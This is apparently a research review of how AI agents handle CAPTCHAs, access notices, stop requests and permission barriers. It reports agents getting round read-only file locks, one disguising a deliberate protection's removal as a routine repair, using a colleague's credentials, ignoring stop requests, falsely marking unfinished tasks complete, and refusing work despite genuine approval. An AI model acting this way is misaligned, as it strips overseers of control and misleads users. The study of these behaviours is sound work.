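Two years later, most models still struggled to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved an average of 93.3% of the puzzles, while various Claude and GPT-4o models solved between 5 and 20%. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models but also fell far short of people. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) records a claim from July 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had clicked through an "I am not a robot" check. The claim came from screenshots on Reddit and had no independent confirmation.

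Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* compares three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 demo page, each running in the open-source scaffold Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were 75 trials across the three models, so if each model had 25, Claude succeeded in one more trial than Gemini.

GPT-5 did worse largely because it kept changing its answers. It clicked and unclicked the same square, reasoned at length between clicks, and ran out of time. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they told every agent to double-check its answer before submitting. Some puzzles replace a picture after the agent clicks on it. Agents often mistook the new picture for an error and undid or repeated their earlier clicks, which led to loops.

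Agents also often went past the limit of five puzzles per trial. Roundtable attributes this partly to trouble counting, so it may not be only excessive persistence. The agents often kept no tally, and it was not always obvious where one puzzle ended and the next began. Roundtable has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds systems for proving that a user is human.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The table gives success rates for five of them. In the last column, a correct answer counts only if the recorded clicks and drags also fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved.

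| Model | Plain pages | Distracting pages | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The other three models, GLM-5V, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-Max, solved no more than about 20% on plain pages.

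The harder puzzles cover only five types and the process check covers eight, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. But Song and colleagues also give plain-page results for those eight types. On these, the process check lowered Opus 4.6's score from 88.0% to 23.8% and Gemini's from 71.3% to 45.0%. Opus could usually find the answer, but it seldom reached it through an accepted sequence of actions.

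On plain pages, Claude Opus 4.6 is about 55 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 20 points ahead of GPT-5.4. On puzzles that require restoring a scrambled picture, Opus succeeded 96.5% of the time and Sonnet never did. A user can therefore infer very little about Claude models in general from Sonnet's failures on such pages.

### Getting the information some other way

An agent that can't pass a CAPTCHA may still be able to finish the task. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied this in *BrowserArena* with 220 tasks on Expedia, a travel website that reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. A typical task was to find the cheapest hotel in a city on certain dates. They ran five models in Browser Use and used o4-mini to identify from the records what each had tried.

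Most models usually tried to reach the page again through a direct link, a search or a new tab. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to a different website much more often than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro also switched websites more often than it opened a new tab. OpenAI's o4-mini tried the widest range of approaches, including several that no other model used.

Anupam and colleagues take this range as a sign that o4-mini is better at getting around CAPTCHAs, but they counted the approaches it tried, not how often it got through. o4-mini also judged its own runs.

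Claude and o4-mini both persisted, but Claude looked for the hotel elsewhere, while o4-mini put more effort into the blocked site. Claude's approach left Expedia's CAPTCHA alone but may not have satisfied a user who had asked for Expedia's prices. If the CAPTCHA was there to keep programs out, Claude's approach was more respectful, though the records don't show that Claude switched for that reason.

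None of the models could ask the user for help during a run, because the scaffold's actions included waiting, searching and marking the task as complete, but not handing control to a person. An agent trained to ask for help would have had to end the run instead, and an observer could easily have counted that as quitting.

The same study also tested obstacles that an agent may not notice. In 80 tasks on the BBC's website, a privacy banner covered part of the page. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that could not see screenshots, never detected the banner, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Its inability to see screenshots apparently led it to report unfinished tasks as complete instead of asking for help.

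### Who decides that an agent should hand over

A developer can put a handover rule in the model's training, in its instructions or in the product around it. The three large developers have described somewhat different arrangements for agents that use a browser or computer:

| Developer | Arrangement as first described | Where the rule sits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Operator, its browser agent from January 2025, asks the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs | Mainly the model's training, with a product feature for taking over |
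| Google | With the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model from October 2025, a separate service checks each proposed action, and developers can require confirmation for risky ones, such as bypassing a CAPTCHA | The product and the instructions |
| Anthropic | Guidance for Claude's computer-use tool advises developers to have a person confirm payments and agreement to terms | The scaffold that each developer builds |

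These arrangements date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have changed them since. They also overlap, because a company can train a model to follow the same rule that its product enforces. If somebody moves the model to another scaffold, it will probably keep the trained habit but lose the product's confirmation screen.

The clearest example of the effect of instructions is *AC4A* (2026), a system that controls what agents can access. The operator uses the agent's instructions to set how it responds when it lacks a permission. In one mode it asks the user, and in another it skips the step. In a third, a language model works out which permission is missing and proposes it for approval. In "YOLO" mode, the software grants the permission automatically, and the agent retries until the action works. The same model could therefore seem far more persistent in YOLO mode than in the mode where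 it asks the user.

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, declined every trial on the study's protected login pages under its safety policy, so its score of zero reflects that policy rather than a lack of skill.

The same may be true of the Claude models in the Village. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through Google's demonstration page in most trials, and Opus 4.6 solved most of the plain-page puzzles in HLL. In both tests, solving the puzzle was the assigned task and didn't bypass a real site's defenses. The Village agents faced the checkbox on a real site, where checking it meant making a false statement. This difference in context could explain the different results, but so could changes in training, because the Village's models were older releases. Running one Claude model on both kinds of page would help settle this.

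### A notice at the door and a request to stop

A site or server can also display its rule in writing. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check the free disk space on a server. They had working credentials, but when they connected, they saw a notice that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect. Without the notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 trials, so any large drop in completion with the notice was due to it.

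In a separate experiment, agents were partway through a health check of the server when a request to stop appeared in the output of one of their commands. An agent counted as stopping only if it issued no further commands.

| Model | Withdrew at the notice | Stopped partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested on this task |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | Did not stop in an earlier version of the test |
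| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o-mini always respected the notice but never stopped once it had begun. Gemini was the least likely of the four to turn back at the start, but it usually stopped when told to. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on which situation is tested.

The GPT models might have ignored the request because it appeared in command output, where attackers sometimes plant false instructions. Munirathinam therefore also sent it as an ordinary message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then mentioned the request in all 20 trials but still finished the remaining steps.

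Only GPT-4o changed its behavior when the instructions said that the server's owner had approved the check, going ahead in four of five trials. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew in all five. Claude Code also withdrew in both of its trials, because it gave the server's notice more weight than a claim of approval. This caution protects servers from users who falsely claim to have permission, but it leads agents to refuse work they are entitled to do when the approval is real.

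On a simulated task, six models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of those. The other five, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20 trials each. In the last part of the experiment, the scaffold scanned each tool result for the request and ended the run itself, and all 120 runs stopped. That result was nearly guaranteed by the design, but it means that an operator who needs an agent to stop doesn't have to depend on the model's cooperation.

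These are mostly older models, each trial took a few minutes at most, and one researcher did the work. The tasks were also harmless, so an agent may have judged that finishing them would do no damage.

### A locked file with no explanation

Coding agents often run into missing permissions with no notice explaining them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had a different model (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra or DeepSeek V4 Pro) continue as the agent. DeepSeek V4 Flash played the user and invented the results of the agent's commands.

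In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file, but the system returned an error because the file was read-only. Each of the three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, Terra most often. They usually changed the file's permissions. If that failed, they often tried something else, and one Kimi run tried six approaches.

The right response to the lock alone was unclear, because files sometimes become read-only by accident and the user had asked for a change that required editing this file. But in one run, Terra found a second protection and recognized it as deliberate. It removed the protection, described this as a routine repair, and continued for another sixty messages without checking with the user.

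Lim and Neo then added a rule to the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek, which had gotten around the lock in nearly every run before, stopped doing so altogether, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, Kimi unlocked the file, read the rule again, and then left the file unchanged and put the new code elsewhere.

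In another scenario, the agent had to submit its code to a shared project, but the site rejected its credentials, and a colleague's valid credentials were in a nearby file. The models each used the colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 of 100 runs, and DeepSeek did so most often. The rate is low partly because in some runs the agent never came across those credentials.

In the most serious DeepSeek case, the agent submitted the user's work under the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, the agent used the colleague's account again to do so.

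The same three models bypassed nearly every locked file but seldom used someone else's login. Even allowing for missed opportunities, this suggests that their behavior depended on the type of barrier as well as its presence.

A third scenario had no barrier, and the user only asked questions about the code. Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of 100 runs, compared with 15 for DeepSeek and 6 for Terra. Some of these edits changed only comments or documentation, which a human reviewer did not count as overstepping. But Kimi also stood out in the test with the explicit rule, so a misunderstanding about one locked file doesn't seem to fully explain its results.

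The study didn't include any Claude or Gemini models as agents. The agents worked inside a minimal imitation of Claude Code and continued sessions that a Claude model had begun, so they might behave differently in work they had started themselves. On the locked file, the automated judge agreed with a human reviewer in all eight cases that the reviewer could decide.

### When persistence goes past the limit

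Developers have reported similar behavior in their own models. Lim and Neo quote Moonshot AI on Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness", which the company suspects came from training on long tasks. They also quote OpenAI on cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user had authorized in order to keep a task running, and Anthropic on rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic found these cases by monitoring internal use of their models, and outside researchers don't have access to those records.

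In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol had cheated more than any other public model in METR's coding tests, but Mythos 5 accounted for most of the Institute's cases. The tests measured different things, so they don't show that one developer's models are generally more likely to go too far.

### Skill, permission and willingness to stop

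The clearest measured differences at CAPTCHAs are in skill, but they depend more on the individual model than on its family. Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer than half as many puzzles as Opus 4.6, and the ranking of the leading models changed when the solving process counted toward the score.

Agents often differ just as much in what they are permitted to do, since a browser that declines every login will always fail where a less restricted one may succeed. Such a rule is usually specific to a product or release, and a company can change it without making the model any more or less persistent. The early Claude models' refusal to check the box could be a habit shared across Claude models, but there is no comparable record of what later ones do on real sites.

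Willingness to stop is the least consistent of the three. Whether GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash was more willing to stop depended on whether the request came before or during the work. Moonshot AI's models also differed between releases. Kimi K2.6 spent some of its time in the Village waiting, whereas Kimi K3 sometimes bypassed a lock it had been told to leave alone. The scaffolds and tasks were different, so this is only weak evidence of a change between releases.

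A fairer test would give several releases from each developer the same blocked step, a working way to ask for help, and clear instructions about what they are allowed to do. It would record separately whether the agent could get past the step, whether it had permission to, and what it did next. If a test doesn't separate these, an agent that hands a payment page back to its owner gets the same score as one that never found the page.
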